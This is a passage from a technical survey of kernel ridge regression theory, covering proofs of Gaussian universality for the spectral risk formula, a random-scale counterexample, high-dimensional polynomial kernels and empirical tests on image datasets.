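The first inequality prevents any linear combination of the leading features from having very heavy tails. The second, the condition on quadratic forms, allows heavier tails than Hanson–Wright, and the factor γ_1 allows larger fluctuations than Gaussian features would have. In the example with 4,950 products, γ_1 is about 20.

**The tail.** Let K_tail be the n × n matrix that the eigenfunctions beyond m contribute to the kernel matrix. With high probability it must satisfy

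‖K_tail − (Σ_{i>m} λ_i) I‖ ≤ γ_2 √(n/r) (δ + Σ_{i>m} λ_i),

for some factor γ_2 ≥ 1. This means that K_tail is close to a multiple of the identity. Its diagonal entries must all be close to their common mean, Σ_{i>m} λ_i, and its off-diagonal entries must be small as a group.

The factor √(n/r) is what we would expect if the off-diagonal entries were independent. Each has mean zero and variance Σ_{i>m} λ_i², which is at most λ_{m+1} Σ_{i>m} λ_i. A symmetric n × n matrix of independent mean-zero entries with variance s² has a largest eigenvalue of about 2s√n. When the ridge is zero, substituting the variance bound for s² gives an upper bound of a constant times √(n/r) Σ_{i>m} λ_i.

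The theorem also requires that the label noise have Gaussian-type tails and that the part of the target beyond m have tails no heavier than those allowed for the leading features. The leading features may have a nonzero mean, so the theorem allows a constant eigenfunction, which the Gaussian surrogate represents badly.

### The theorem and its proof

Under these conditions, and with high probability over the training set, Misiakiewicz and Saeed prove that

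|test risk − formula| / formula is at most of order γ_1/√n + γ_2 √(n/r),

up to powers of log n and a factor that grows when δ + Σ_{i>m} λ_i is much smaller than λ_1. If the whole feature vector satisfies the quadratic-form condition with γ_1 = 1, no cut is necessary, and the relative error is n^(−1/2) up to logarithms. This holds for every target with finite variance.

Jacot and colleagues' earlier bound assumed Gaussian features and still needed a ridge much larger than √n · Σλ_i. With this theorem, a ridge comparable to the largest eigenvalue is enough, however large n is. The theorem can also cover ridgeless regression, with the tail acting as the ridge, but only if the tail is heavy enough. For eigenvalues i^(−α), concentrated features and zero ridge, the tail's part of the error bound is about (m/n)^(α−3/2), which shrinks when α is below 3/2 and m grows slightly faster than n. For α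 = 2, no choice of m works. Cheng and Montanari's separate ridgeless theorem covers α = 2 for the variance.

The bound is a weak numerical guarantee for a given n. For features that satisfy the Hanson–Wright inequality, it contains the factor (log n)^3.5, which exceeds √n until n is about two billion, and its constants are unspecified. The theorem explains why the error shrinks, but simulations are needed to measure how small it is at practical sample sizes.

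The proof first removes the tail. Since K_tail is nearly a multiple of the identity, the matrix that KRR inverts, K_n + δI, is nearly the kernel matrix of the leading eigenfunctions with the larger ridge δ + Σ_{i>m} λ_i. The formula treats the tail in the same way. When r is much larger than n, the tail eigenvalues are far below κ, so each term λ_i/(λ_i + κ) is close to λ_i/κ, and the equation for κ becomes

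Σ_{i≤m} λ_i/(λ_i + κ) + (δ + Σ_{i>m} λ_i)/κ = n.

This is the original equation for m eigenfunctions with the larger ridge. The tail of the target behaves like additional label noise with variance Σ_{i>m} v_i², because KRR cannot learn it from n samples.

The remaining problem has m features. The risk depends on a few traces that involve the inverse matrix G, and Misiakiewicz and Saeed bound the error in each trace in two steps. They first show that the trace is close to its average by revealing the training samples one at a time and bounding how much each new sample can change the expected final value. They then show that the average is close to the formula by leaving one sample out, as in the Gaussian derivation, and using the quadratic-form condition where that derivation used the Gaussian variance.

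### Which kernels satisfy the conditions

Ridge regression on the outputs of a neural network layer with fixed weights, for example, satisfies the conditions with γ_1 = 1 when the inputs are independent Gaussians, the weight matrix has bounded norm and the activation function has bounded slope. For nonlinear kernels on the raw inputs, the usual starting point is hypercontractivity, which means that every linear combination of the leading eigenfunctions has higher moments bounded in terms of its variance. Polynomials of a fixed degree have this property if the inputs are independent Gaussians or uniform on a sphere or hypercube.

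Hypercontractivity alone gives γ_1 = √m, which puts √(m/n) in the error bound, so the theorem is useful only if m is much smaller than n. For polynomials on these three input distributions, Misiakiewicz and Saeed obtain γ_1 = √(m/d) up to logarithmic factors, where d is the input dimension, which makes the theorem useful even when m is comparable to n. They carry out the full argument for kernels on the sphere that depend only on the angle between inputs. *Learning between the peaks* builds on these results for polynomial kernels on Gaussian inputs with unequal variances.

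All of these proofs start from explicit eigenfunctions. For a Gaussian kernel on photographs, nobody has a formula for the eigenfunctions, and a finite dataset gives only rough estimates of the ones with small eigenvalues. The quadratic-form condition also can't be tested on a finite sample, because it covers every matrix A and very unlikely deviations. Misiakiewicz and Saeed call their assumptions hard to verify and propose replacing them with more interpretable ones.

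### A counterexample with a random scale

The earlier coin-toss example, with 200 equal eigenvalues, 100 samples, noise variance 0.1 and no ridge, shows that the quadratic-form condition cannot simply be dropped. Its feature vector is √s · g, where g is a vector of 200 independent standard Gaussians and s is 0 or 2 with equal chance. The formula predicts a risk of 0.70, and a short calculation gives the true value.

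On average, 50 samples have nonzero features. Ridgeless regression then recovers only the projection of the weight vector onto a random 50-dimensional subspace of a 200-dimensional space, which loses three quarters of the squared length. Fitting the label noise adds 0.05 · 50/149 ≈ 0.017 to the risk, with 0.05 in place of 0.1 because the nonzero features are √2 times larger. The noise in the test label adds 0.1, so the total risk is about 0.87.

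Every linear combination of these features has thin tails, since it never exceeds √2 times a Gaussian variable. The features are also hypercontractive. Only the quadratic-form condition fails. The squared length of the feature vector is either 0 or about 400, while its mean is 200 and ‖B‖_F is about 14, so γ_1 must be at least about 14 and γ_1/√n at least about 1.4. Increasing the numbers of samples and features together does not reduce this ratio.

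The derivation can be repaired for this case. For a sample with squared scale s, the quadratic form q_j is close to st instead of t, where t is its average over all samples. Carrying s through the leave-one-sample calculation turns the equation for κ into

n · E[st/(1 + st)] = Σ L_i.

With s always equal to 1, this is the original equation. As the ridge goes to zero, t grows without bound, so the average on the left tends to the probability that s is not zero. The learnabilities then sum to 50 instead of 100, which gives κ = 3 and L_i = 1/4 instead of the formula's κ = 1 and L_i = 1/2. The equations for squared loss in *Classification of Heavy-tailed Features in High Dimensions* (2023) have a similar structure. They depend on the scale only through the averages of 1/(1 + vs) and its square, where v is a number that the equations determine.

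The size of the error depends on n. The table gives the exact expected risk for Gaussian features and for random-scale features when exactly half of the samples are informative.

| Training examples | Gaussian features | Random scale |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.701 | 0.867 |
| 200 | infinite | 0.651 |
| 300 | 0.302 | 0.503 |
| 400 | 0.201 | infinite |
| 1,000 | 0.125 | 0.133 |
| 10,000 | 0.1020 | 0.1021 |

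With Gaussian features, the risk is infinite when the number of samples equals the number of features. With the random scale, it is infinite at 400 samples, where the formula predicts a risk of 0.2. At 10,000 samples the difference is almost gone. This agrees with the theorem, because hypercontractivity gives an error of about √(200/n), which is small once n is much larger than the number of features.

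### Elliptical and heavy-tailed features

Statisticians had used elliptical features like these to argue against Gaussian universality well before the recent work on kernels. *Can we trust the bootstrap in high-dimension?* (2016) summarizes the standard model, in which each feature vector is a linear map of independent variables, multiplied by its own random scale with mean square 1. *Asymptotics For High Dimensional Regression M-Estimates* (2016) recounts that El Karoui used elliptical models in 2009 to refute claims of universality in random matrix theory, and it concludes that studies limited to Gaussian-like features are "of very limited statistical interest". In 2011 El Karoui and colleagues showed that the error of robust regression depends on the distribution of the scale.

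This conclusion is too strong for squared loss. If the scale s is never zero and the labels have no noise, ridgeless regression has exactly the same expected risk for every distribution of s with mean 1. The fitted weights are the projection of the true weights onto the span of the training vectors, and rescaling those vectors does not change their span.

Label noise breaks the equality, because its contribution to the risk is multiplied by the average of 1/s. If s is 0.1 or 1.9 with equal chance in the example above, again with 100 samples, the average of 1/s is about 5.3 and the risk is 1.13, which is higher than when half of the feature vectors are zero. Ridgeless regression has to fit the noisy label of an input even if its feature vector is tiny, which requires large weights.

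*High-dimensional robust regression under heavy-tailed data* (Adomaityte, Defilippis and colleagues, 2023) treats the elliptical case for many losses, including distributions of the scale with infinite variance. Its results come from the replica method, so they are not proofs, but they match simulations with 1,000 features. For ridge regression, the error in the weights at a fixed ratio of samples to features depends on the whole distribution of the scale. As that ratio grows, the error falls in inverse proportion to it, with a leading coefficient that depends only on the second moments of the features and the noise. The Gaussian prediction is therefore right in the limit of many samples per feature, but can be wrong at a finite ratio.

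If the second moment of the features is infinite, the error falls faster than in the Gaussian case. But then the features have no finite eigenvalues, so there is no Gaussian surrogate to compare with.

Adomaityte and colleagues also tested the theory on real features, the daily returns of 858 New York Stock Exchange stocks over 2,519 days. They generated the labels from a linear model with Gaussian noise and fitted ridge regression to samples of different sizes. The Gaussian prediction did not match the measured error, and a prediction that included the power-law tails of the returns came much closer. However, both predictions assumed equal variance in all directions, although stock returns are strongly correlated. The Gaussian prediction was therefore not the full Gaussian surrogate, and ignoring the correlations may explain some of its mismatch.

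The 2026 literature still requires concentration. *Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization* assumes a Poincaré inequality, which bounds the variance of any smooth function of a sample by a constant times its average squared gradient. In its experiment with 50 samples of 30 independent two-peaked features, the Gaussian surrogate gives the correct risk for squared loss. Features with a random scale violate the assumption. In the example where the scale s is 0 or 2, the length of the feature vector is either 0 or about 20, with a variance of about 100, although the length function has a gradient of size 1.

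### Looking for the problem in a kernel matrix

A scale common to all features would show up in K(x,x), which is the squared length of ψ(x). The Gaussian kernel has K(x,x) = 1 at every input, so the scale in the counterexample cannot occur. However, the quadratic form that matters is ψᵀG₋ⱼψ, which gives most weight to directions the other samples have not covered. It can vary a great deal even when the length of ψ is constant, for instance when one-dimensional inputs leave some regions sparsely sampled.

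Anyone with a training set can measure this variation without knowing the eigenfunctions, because

δ · [(K_n + δI)⁻¹]_jj = 1/(1 + q_j).

If the diagonal entries of the inverse kernel matrix are nearly equal, the q_j are too. A related check is to compare two estimates of the test risk. Leave-one-out cross-validation predicts each training label from the other samples and averages the squared errors. The error on sample j equals its training residual divided by 1/(1 + q_j). Generalized cross-validation, which is the same as Jacot and colleagues' estimator, instead divides every residual by the average of the 1/(1 + q_j). Misiakiewicz and Saeed prove that under their conditions generalized cross-validation is accurate for all ridges in a range at once, including zero if the tail is heavy enough.

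In the counterexample with 100 samples and a ridge close to zero, leave-one-out cross-validation gives about 0.87, the correct value. Generalized cross-validation gives about 0.2, because the residuals of the 50 zero vectors dominate both its numerator and its denominator. Agreement between the two estimates would be weaker evidence than this disagreement, since it tests the quadratic-form condition for only one matrix A.

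## Proofs for particular kernels in high dimension

Theorists have most thoroughly studied inner-product kernels, K(x,x') = h(⟨x,x'⟩/d), with inputs uniform on the sphere of radius √d in d dimensions or on the hypercube {−1,1}^d. On these inputs the Gaussian kernel is also an inner-product kernel, because all the inputs have the same length, so the distance between two of them depends only on their inner product.

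The eigenfunctions here are polynomials in the d input coordinates. With d = 100, there are 176,750 of them up to degree 3, all determined by the same 100 numbers. The Gaussian surrogate treats them as independent variables, yet it has the same test risk as the original problem in the limit of large d. The proofs are for the polynomial regime, in which the sample size n grows as a fixed power of d.

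### One eigenvalue for each degree

On the sphere, the eigenfunctions of degree k are the spherical harmonics of that degree, and rotational symmetry gives them all the same eigenvalue. This eigenvalue is μ_k/N_k, where N_k is the number of harmonics of degree k and μ_k is the part of K(x,x) that comes from them. For a smooth function h, μ_k approaches the k-th Taylor coefficient of h as d grows, while N_k grows like d^k/k!. For d = 100, there are 100 harmonics of degree 1, 5,049 of degree 2 and 171,600 of degree 3.

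For example, the Gaussian kernel of width √d equals exp(⟨x,x'⟩/d − 1) on this sphere. At d = 100 its eigenvalues are about 3.7 × 10⁻³ for degree 1, 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ for degree 2 and 3.5 × 10⁻⁷ for degree 3. The eigenvalues of neighbouring groups differ by a factor of about 100, so the effective regularization κ can be close to only one of them at a time. KRR almost completely learns the groups with eigenvalues far above κ and partly learns the group with eigenvalue near κ. The groups with eigenvalues far below κ form the tail, which acts as an extra ridge.

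The table gives the spectral risk formula's values for this kernel at zero ridge.

| Training examples | Learnability, degree 1 | Degree 2 | Degree 3 | E_0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.44 | 0.01 | below 0.001 | 1.26 |
| 1,000 | 0.93 | 0.12 | 0.001 | 1.19 |
| 5,000 | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.01 | 1.42 |
| 20,000 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.07 | 1.32 |
| 170,000 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.57 | 1.57 |

With 5,000 examples, n is about equal to the number of degree-2 modes, and KRR learns roughly half of each mode. Of the total learnability of 5,000, about 2,616 goes to degree 2. Another 2,284 goes to degree 3 and above, where it is spread over so many modes that it contributes almost nothing to prediction. The overfitting coefficient rises each time n reaches the number of modes in a group and falls in between. With enough noise, the test risk also rises and falls several times as n grows, which is called multiple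 descent.

### Why dependent polynomials still concentrate

On the hypercube, *Spectrum of inner-product kernel matrices in the polynomial regime* has a short proof that the quadratic form ψ(x)ᵀAψ(x) concentrates, and the degree-2 case shows the idea.

The degree-2 eigenfunctions are the 4,950 products x_i x_j. Multiplying x_1x_2 by x_1x_3 gives x_2x_3, because x_1² = 1. The same holds with x_1 replaced by any coordinate other than x_2 and x_3, so 98 different pairs of eigenfunctions have the product x_2x_3. With Gaussian features, these 98 products would be uncorrelated. The repetition raises the variance of the quadratic form from the Gaussian value of 2 Tr(A²) to at most 196 Tr(A²), where A now acts on the unscaled eigenfunctions. The standard deviation can therefore be about ten times the Gaussian value.

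They are still small compared with the size of the whole group. If the eigenvalues of A lie between 0 and 1, the standard deviation of the quadratic form is at most about 2/√d times the number of modes, or 20% at d = 100. The same argument works for a general degree ℓ, because at most about d^(ℓ−1) pairs share a product, while the group has about d^ℓ/ℓ! modes. Each eigenfunction depends on only a few coordinates, which keeps the dependence local. On the sphere this is only approximately true, and the proof is much longer.

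Symmetry also helps by fixing the length of the feature vector. On the hypercube, each product squares to 1, so the squared length is always 4,950, whereas it varied in the earlier example with products of Gaussian inputs. On the sphere, the squared length of each group is constant too.

Low-degree polynomial features aren't enough. *Spectrum of inner-product kernel matrices in the polynomial regime* gives a counterexample on the hypercube, which takes all the parities of some fixed degree in the first d − 1 coordinates and multiplies each by (x_d − 1)/√2. The new features are still uncorrelated polynomials of unit size, but they all vanish whenever x_d = 1. This is the coin-toss example again, with x_d as the coin. The squared length of the feature vector stays random however large d is, because x_d enters every feature. An inner-product kernel cannot single out a coordinate in this way.

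### Sample sizes between two groups

The easier theorems cover sample sizes that are far from the size of any group. Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2021), in *Generalization error of random features and kernel methods*, proved a result of this kind for any kernel that meets three conditions:

- The leading eigenfunctions are hypercontractive.
- The tail beyond the first m eigenfunctions has nearly the same value K_tail(x,x) at most inputs.
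- There is a gap in the spectrum at m, in the sense that n is much larger than Σ_{i>m} λ_i/λ_m and much smaller than Σ_{i>m} λ_i/λ_{m+1}.

KRR then learns the first m components of the target and none of the rest. Its risk above the noise is the variance of the unlearned components, up to an error negligible compared with the target's total variance. This holds for any fixed target and for every ridge from zero up to some threshold, and no other kernel machine does better. On the sphere and hypercube, the risk falls in steps as n grows, because KRR fits the best polynomial of degree ℓ when n lies well between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1).

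For KRR, Mei and colleagues also have a version that does not need the gap. In it, KRR acts like ridge regression on unlimited data with a larger ridge, so it shrinks each component separately. The formula predicts the same behavior when E is close to 1.

These results are weak evidence for the Gaussian design ansatz. With a gap, each L_i is close to 0 or 1 and E is close to 1, so these cases test little of the formula. Any features would give the same answer if the sample covariance of their leading modes is accurate and their tail acts as a ridge.

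The dimension in practice may also be too small for a clean gap. For the Gaussian kernel at d = 100, the gap after degree 1 requires n to be far above 70 and far below about 7,200. At n = 700, about a factor of ten from each bound, the formula gives learnabilities of 0.90 for degree 1 and 0.08 for degree 2, instead of 1 and 0.

### Sample sizes that match a group

When n is proportional to d^ℓ, KRR learns the degree-ℓ modes partly, and the distribution of the features could matter much more. *Spectrum of inner-product kernel matrices in the polynomial regime* handles this case on the sphere and the hypercube by splitting the kernel matrix into three parts:

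- The degrees below ℓ contribute a matrix of low rank with very large eigenvalues, and KRR learns these degrees completely.
- The degrees above ℓ contribute approximately a multiple of the identity, which adds to the ridge.
- Degree ℓ itself contributes a random matrix whose eigenvalues follow the Marchenko–Pastur law in the limit. This is the same distribution that a matrix built from independent Gaussian features would have.

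The paper then proves Gaussian universality directly by showing that the difference in test risk between KRR and ridge regression on independent Gaussian features goes to zero. The Gaussian model in this theorem keeps the constant eigenfunction as a constant. According to the paper, similar results follow with little extra work for some kernels that are invariant under cyclic shifts and for some convolutional kernels.

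The proof requires a random target whose coefficients of degree ℓ and above are independent with mean zero. *Sharp Asymptotics of Kernel Ridge Regression Beyond the Linear Regime*, which appeared at almost the same time, instead covers a target on the sphere that depends on x only through its projection on one direction. The coefficients all come from that direction, so they depend on each other. Xiao, Hu and co-authors (2022) also derived exact limits on the sphere for n proportional to any power of d.

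Misiakiewicz and Saeed later removed the restriction on the target. For inner-product kernels on the sphere, they proved that the relative error of the formula is at most of order

√(d^(ℓ−1)/n) + √(n/d^(ℓ+1)),

up to logarithmic factors, where ℓ is the integer closest to log n/log d. The bound covers all sample sizes, including those between two groups. For d = 100 and n = 5,000 the expression is about 0.21, before the unspecified constant and the logarithms. In their 2024 simulations the formula did much better than this bound suggests. With d = 24, no ridge and three different kernels, it closely followed the measured test error from 2 to 20,000 samples, through several rises and falls.

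### How high the peaks are

The formula simplifies near a peak, because only one group matters. Let N be the number of degree-ℓ modes and write

ρ = (δ + Σ_{k>ℓ} μ_k)/μ_ℓ

for the total ridge, explicit and implicit, relative to the weight of degree ℓ. Let x be κ divided by the eigenvalue of the group. If we ignore the few modes of lower degree, the equation for κ becomes

1/(1 + x) + ρ/x = n/N.

Maximizing E over n gives a peak at n = (1 + ρ)N, where x = √(ρ/(1 + ρ)) and

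E = (1 + x)/(2x).

For small ρ the peak is about 1/(2√ρ) high and close to n = N, where *Spectrum of inner-product kernel matrices in the polynomial regime* places it. A polynomial kernel of degree 2 has no modes above degree 2, so ρ = 0 without an explicit ridge. At d = 100, its predicted risk becomes infinite at n = 5,150, the number of modes up to degree 2. The Gaussian kernel above has ρ ≈ 0.42 for degree 2, so its predicted risk has only a broad hump, with a maximum of about 1.46 near n = 7,500.

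*Sharp Asymptotics of Kernel Ridge Regression Beyond the Linear Regime* plots an example that shows all three cases. Its kernel is h(t) = 1 + t + t²/2 + t³/30, with a ridge of 0.0001. The values of ρ for degrees 1, 2 and 3 are about 0.53, 0.067 and 0.003, so E peaks at about 1.3, 2.5 and 9.6. The plotted test error has no peak at the first transition, a modest one at the second and a sharp one at the third.

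Since the part of the target above degree ℓ acts like label noise, a peak can occur even when the labels have no noise.

The theorems at n proportional to d^ℓ are much stronger evidence for universality than the staircase, because the Gaussian prediction is exact in the limit even though the learnability of the main group is neither 0 nor 1 and E can be large.

### Inputs with unequal variances

When inputs vary more in some directions than in others, as real inputs do, modes of the same degree no longer share an eigenvalue. Pandit, Wang and Zhu (2025), in *Universality of Kernel Random Matrices and Kernel Regression in the Quadratic Regime*, allow inputs with a general covariance matrix when n is proportional to d². They don't assume a specific distribution, but they require the low-order moments of the inputs to match those of a Gaussian vector. Inputs on the sphere fail this condition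 because their first eight moments do not all match.

Their proof shows, without using eigenfunctions, that the kernel matrix is close to a sum of four matrices: a constant matrix and multiples of the matrix of inner products, its entrywise square, and the identity. The coefficients differ from those of a plain Taylor expansion because, for Gaussian inputs, the cube of ⟨x,x'⟩ is correlated with ⟨x,x'⟩, so a cubic term in the kernel partly acts as a linear one.

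From this approximation they derive the limiting training and test errors for random targets and for targets aligned with the input covariance. For random targets, they also verify that generalized cross-validation is a consistent estimator of the test error. When all the variances are equal, their formula agrees with that of Xiao and co-authors for the sphere. The result is new even for standard Gaussian inputs, but it covers only one power of d and requires a smoother kernel than the results on the sphere do.

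To go beyond n proportional to d², one needs to know the eigenvalues. Wortsman and Loureiro (2025) bounded them for polynomial kernels h(t) = Σ h_m t^m with nonnegative coefficients, evaluated at t = ⟨x,x'⟩, on Gaussian inputs whose coordinates have variances σ_1, …, σ_d. Expanding ⟨x,x'⟩^m gives one term for each product of m coordinates, and each such product accounts for one eigenvalue. For the coordinates i_1, …, i_m, the eigenvalue is

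h_m · m! · σ_{i_1} σ_{i_2} ⋯ σ_{i_m},

up to constant factors that do not depend on d.

*Learning between the peaks* (August 2026) builds on these bounds. With the variances scaled to sum to 1, the paper proves that the expression is asymptotically exact if Σσ_j² goes to zero. For variances proportional to j^(−α), it also proves that the spectral risk formula holds with a relative error that goes to zero as n grows. The eigenfunctions are not known explicitly in this setting, but they are hypercontractive because they are polynomials of bounded degree in Gaussian variables. The paper shows that they are close to Hermite polynomials when Σσ_j² is small.

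### Weak anisotropy: lower peaks and earlier learning

The behaviour depends on whether α is below or above 1. For α < 1, which the paper calls weak anisotropy, the sum Σ j^(−α) grows with d, so the inputs remain high-dimensional. The eigenvalues of degree m range from about d^(−m(1−α)) down to d^(−m). The ranges for degrees m and m + 1 overlap when α exceeds 1/(m + 1).

The peaks in variance, the error due to label noise, still occur when n is proportional to d, d² and so on, but they become lower as α grows and disappear as α approaches 1. Solving the paper's equations for n proportional to d, with the higher-degree part of the kernel adding a ridge of 0.01 times h_1, gives a peak E of about 5.5 for α = 0, 4.9 for α = 0.5 and 2.9 for α = 0.9, so moderate anisotropy lowers the first peak only slightly. In the paper's simulations with pure-noise labels and no ridge, the variance settled at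 the predicted constant when n was proportional to an integer power of d, and fell to zero at the predicted rate when n grew like d^0.7.

KRR can also learn some targets earlier. If a target depends mainly on the input directions with the largest variances, KRR learns its degree-m part once n exceeds about d^(m(1−α)), instead of d^m. With α = 0.5, it can learn a quadratic function of the first coordinate from a number of samples of order d, whereas a quadratic function of the last coordinate still requires order d². (Applying the theory to such specific functions relies on a conjecture that Hermite polynomials can replace the true eigenfunctions.)

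The bias therefore no longer drops at the same n where the variance peaks. A well-aligned target uses a few modes with large eigenvalues, and κ falls below these eigenvalues at smaller n. For most modes of the same degree, this happens only when n reaches d^m, and they then produce a variance peak without a matching drop in bias.

### Strong anisotropy and the limits of the proofs

When anisotropy is strong (α > 1), Σ j^(−α) stays finite, and the problem behaves like one with fixed dimension and a large sample. The kernel's eigenvalues decay with the same exponent α, up to logarithmic factors. At zero ridge, the formula gives a variance proportional to σ²(α − 1) that does not depend on n, so the peaks disappear. This matches the earlier power-law example, where E_0 tended to α. With a constant ridge, the variance falls like n^(−1+1/α), up to logarithmic factors.

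The paper's appendix only sketches the proof for strong anisotropy, and it requires a ridge that stays above a positive constant, because the eigenvalue tail is too small to act as one. The argument therefore doesn't prove that KRR's actual variance at zero ridge matches the constant variance given by the formula.

Convergence can be very slow even when the anisotropy is weak. When n is proportional to an integer power of d, the error bound contains a term of order √(Σσ_j²). For α between 0.5 and 1, this term shrinks like d^(−(1−α)). For α = 0.9, raising d from 100 to 10,000 reduces it by only about 37%.

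All of these theorems also assume a known input distribution or, for Pandit and colleagues, moments that match a Gaussian's. The kernels are inner-product kernels, and *Learning between the peaks* further restricts them to polynomials of fixed degree, which excludes the Gaussian kernel. The hypercube with d = 100 has as many parities of degree 98 as of degree 2, and some non-smooth kernels, such as one derived from an infinitely wide ReLU network, give both groups substantial weight. KRR can then learn very high degrees alongside low ones, and the limiting spectrum is harder to analyse.

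All of these error bounds shrink only as d grows, so they do not apply to domains of fixed low dimension, such as the circle. There, adding samples never makes the dependence among eigenfunctions local.

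## Tests on real datasets

Nobody can check whether real data such as photographs or sensor readings meet the conditions of these proofs, so the evidence for such data comes from experiments that compare the spectral risk formula's predictions with the measured test error of KRR.

### How a test works

The experimenter starts with a large pool of M labelled examples and a kernel. Diagonalizing the M × M kernel matrix, divided by M, gives M estimated eigenvalues. The eigenvectors, multiplied by √M, give the values of the eigenfunctions φ_i at the pool's inputs. The target coefficient v_i is the average over the pool of the label times φ_i(x). The formula then gives a predicted risk for each sample size n and ridge δ, which the experimenter compares with the measured risk of KRR trained on random subsets of n examples.

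Label noise needs no separate estimate, because a wrong label in the pool becomes part of the target function. In *More Than a Toy*, Wei, Hu and Steinhardt (2022) prove more generally that any noisy regression problem is the limit of noiseless ones with one extra feature, so in high dimensions nobody can distinguish noise from a complicated target.

Simon and colleagues note that the procedure takes about as much computation as running KRR once on the whole pool. It also uses more labels than the KRR fits it predicts. It can therefore test the theory, but it doesn't save practitioners any work.

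A finite pool can mislead in several ways, depending on where the test examples come from. Canatar and colleagues draw training and test data from the same pool. The pool is then the entire distribution and its eigenvalues are exact, but the measured risk includes points that KRR has already seen. Simon and colleagues instead use separate test images, with a pool of about 10,000 training images. The formula's prediction R_pool averages over all M pool points, n of which are training points, so they solve

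M · R_pool = n · R_train + (M − n) · R_new

for R_new, the risk on unseen points. At zero ridge the training risk is zero, so the uncorrected prediction is too low by a fraction n/M. With 2,000 training examples and a pool of 10,000, it is 20% too low.

The corrected prediction is more accurate than the eigenvalues used to compute it. A training set drawn without repeats from a random pool is a random sample from the original distribution, and the rest of the pool is fresh test data. The risk on the rest of the pool, averaged over pools, therefore exactly equals the expected test risk for the original distribution, however small M is. So if the formula is accurate for the pool, errors in the eigenvalues do not bias the predicted risk.

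The missing modes do affect other quantities estimated from the spectrum. The pool has at most M nonzero eigenvalues, and these must add up to the average of K(x,x), so the remaining modes absorb the weight of the missing ones. At zero ridge, if the random matrix approximation holds, the equation for κ gives an effective regularization for the pool that is (1 − n/M) times the true one. Wei and colleagues plotted spectra estimated from increasing numbers of CIFAR-100 images (small photographs in 100 classes) and found that they converge slowly, so the decay seen at one pool size may not be the true decay. They report that Loureiro and co-authors (2021), who extended the theory to other convex losses, noted the same difficulty.

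Agreement in total risk can also hide errors in single modes. Suppose a target has equal weight on two modes, and the formula gives both a learnability of 0.5 while the true values are 0.4 and 0.6. The true bias is then 0.26 of the target's variance instead of the predicted 0.25, so an error of about 20% in each learnability changes the bias by only 4%. Such offsetting errors are likely near zero ridge, where the learnabilities must add up to n whatever the features are.

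### Early tests on digits and small photographs

The first tests used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. In 2020, Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan tested the formula with training and test data drawn from the same pool, and Canatar and colleagues later used the same design.

In one experiment, Canatar and colleagues used KRR to distinguish 0s from 1s, and 8s from 9s, averaging the error over 50 training sets. Their kernel was the neural tangent kernel of a two-layer network, which describes the network's training in the limit of infinite width. The measured errors followed the predicted curves for both tasks, including the much faster fall in error for 0s and 1s. The eigenvalues alone cannot explain this difference, since they are nearly the same for the two tasks. The error falls faster for 0s and 1s because more of the weight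 of that task's target lies on the leading eigenfunctions.

Canatar and colleagues also ran a Gaussian kernel with a small ridge on MNIST and CIFAR-10, first with the original labels and then with added label noise of variance 0.5. With the noise, the risk rose to a peak and fell again as n grew, as the formula predicted. They also measured the bias and the variance separately, by averaging the fitted functions over 150 training sets, and both matched the formula. This is a stricter test than comparing total risk, because errors in the two parts cannot cancel. They report that the formula describes the average risk well even for a few samples, although the risk then varies widely between training sets.

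Simon and colleagues tested the predictions with the neural tangent kernel of a four-hidden-layer network on four two-class tasks from MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 15 repetitions. They found good agreement for both the risk and the learnability of the whole target, which is Σ L_i v_i² for a target of unit variance. This learnability is linear in the L_i, so it weights errors differently from the risk. They also split the MNIST digits into 0–4 and 5–9 and varied the ridge over a wide range. The predicted curves stayed within one standard deviation of the measured ones for every way of splitting the digits that they tried.

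These papers show the agreement between predicted and measured test risk in plots and give no error percentages, so "within one standard deviation" is the most precise statement available. The tests all use squared loss and cover only a few kinds of images. Simon and colleagues chose not to run larger experiments, partly because diagonalizing much larger kernel matrices takes a lot of computation and partly because they thought Wei and colleagues had already supplied the evidence. But Wei and colleagues tested a different estimate of the risk.

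### Estimating the risk from the training set alone

Generalized cross-validation, which Craven and Wahba introduced in 1978, corrects the training risk for overfitting. If μ_1, …, μ_n are the eigenvalues of the training kernel matrix K_n, the estimate is

training risk / (average of δ/(δ + μ_j))².

The average in the denominator is 1 − (total learnability)/n. For example, if the total learnability is 0.6n, the denominator is 0.4² = 0.16, and a training risk of 0.02 gives an estimated test risk of 0.125. Multiplying out gives the formula that Jacot and colleagues derived from Gaussian features and named the kernel alignment risk estimator. This estimator has a finite limit as the ridge goes to zero, even though the training risk and the denominator both go to zero.

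Jacot and colleagues tested the estimator on 2,000 MNIST images of 7s and 9s, labeled 1 and −1, and on 1,000 samples with 31 features each from Higgs, a particle-physics dataset. They varied the ridge over eight orders of magnitude and the kernel width over about two, for the Gaussian kernel, the Laplace kernel exp(−‖x−x'‖/ℓ) and a similar kernel that uses the sum of absolute differences. The estimated curves closely followed the risk measured on 1,000 other samples. On MNIST, the estimator gave the same best ridge and width as fourfold cross-validation, while the likelihood criterion common in Gaussian process regression gave larger ridges. With only 100 or 500 training digits, the estimate tracked the risk on average over ten training sets.

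The published version of the paper, from late 2020, assumes that the observations have mean zero. Jacot and colleagues nevertheless used uncentred kernels such as the Gaussian one, whose leading eigenfunction is nearly constant when the kernel is wide. This probably does little harm, because the leading mode's eigenvalue is so large that KRR learns the mode almost completely from a few samples, whatever the mode's distribution.

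The estimator's success is a weaker test of the spectral risk formula than a prediction from the spectrum would be. The estimator uses neither the eigenvalues of the distribution nor the target coefficients. It takes κ from the training kernel matrix and starts from the training error of the same fit whose test error it estimates, so it tests only the ratio between training and test risk. When the ridge is large, this ratio is close to 1 and the test is nearly trivial.

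Generalized cross-validation can fail where the formula is accurate, although Simon and colleagues expect the two methods to succeed or fail in exactly the same cases. Their expectation is reasonable, since both methods work when the leave-one-out quantities q_j are nearly equal for all training points. But consider the earlier example without label noise, with 200 equal eigenvalues, 100 samples and no ridge, where a random factor s of 0.1 or 1.9 multiplies the squared length of each feature vector. The formula's prediction of 0.5 is correct there, while generalized cross-validation gives about 0.09. So the accuracy of one method on real data does not establish the accuracy of the other, although it does suggest that the q_j vary little there, which is the main condition behind the formula.

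### Kernels taken from trained networks

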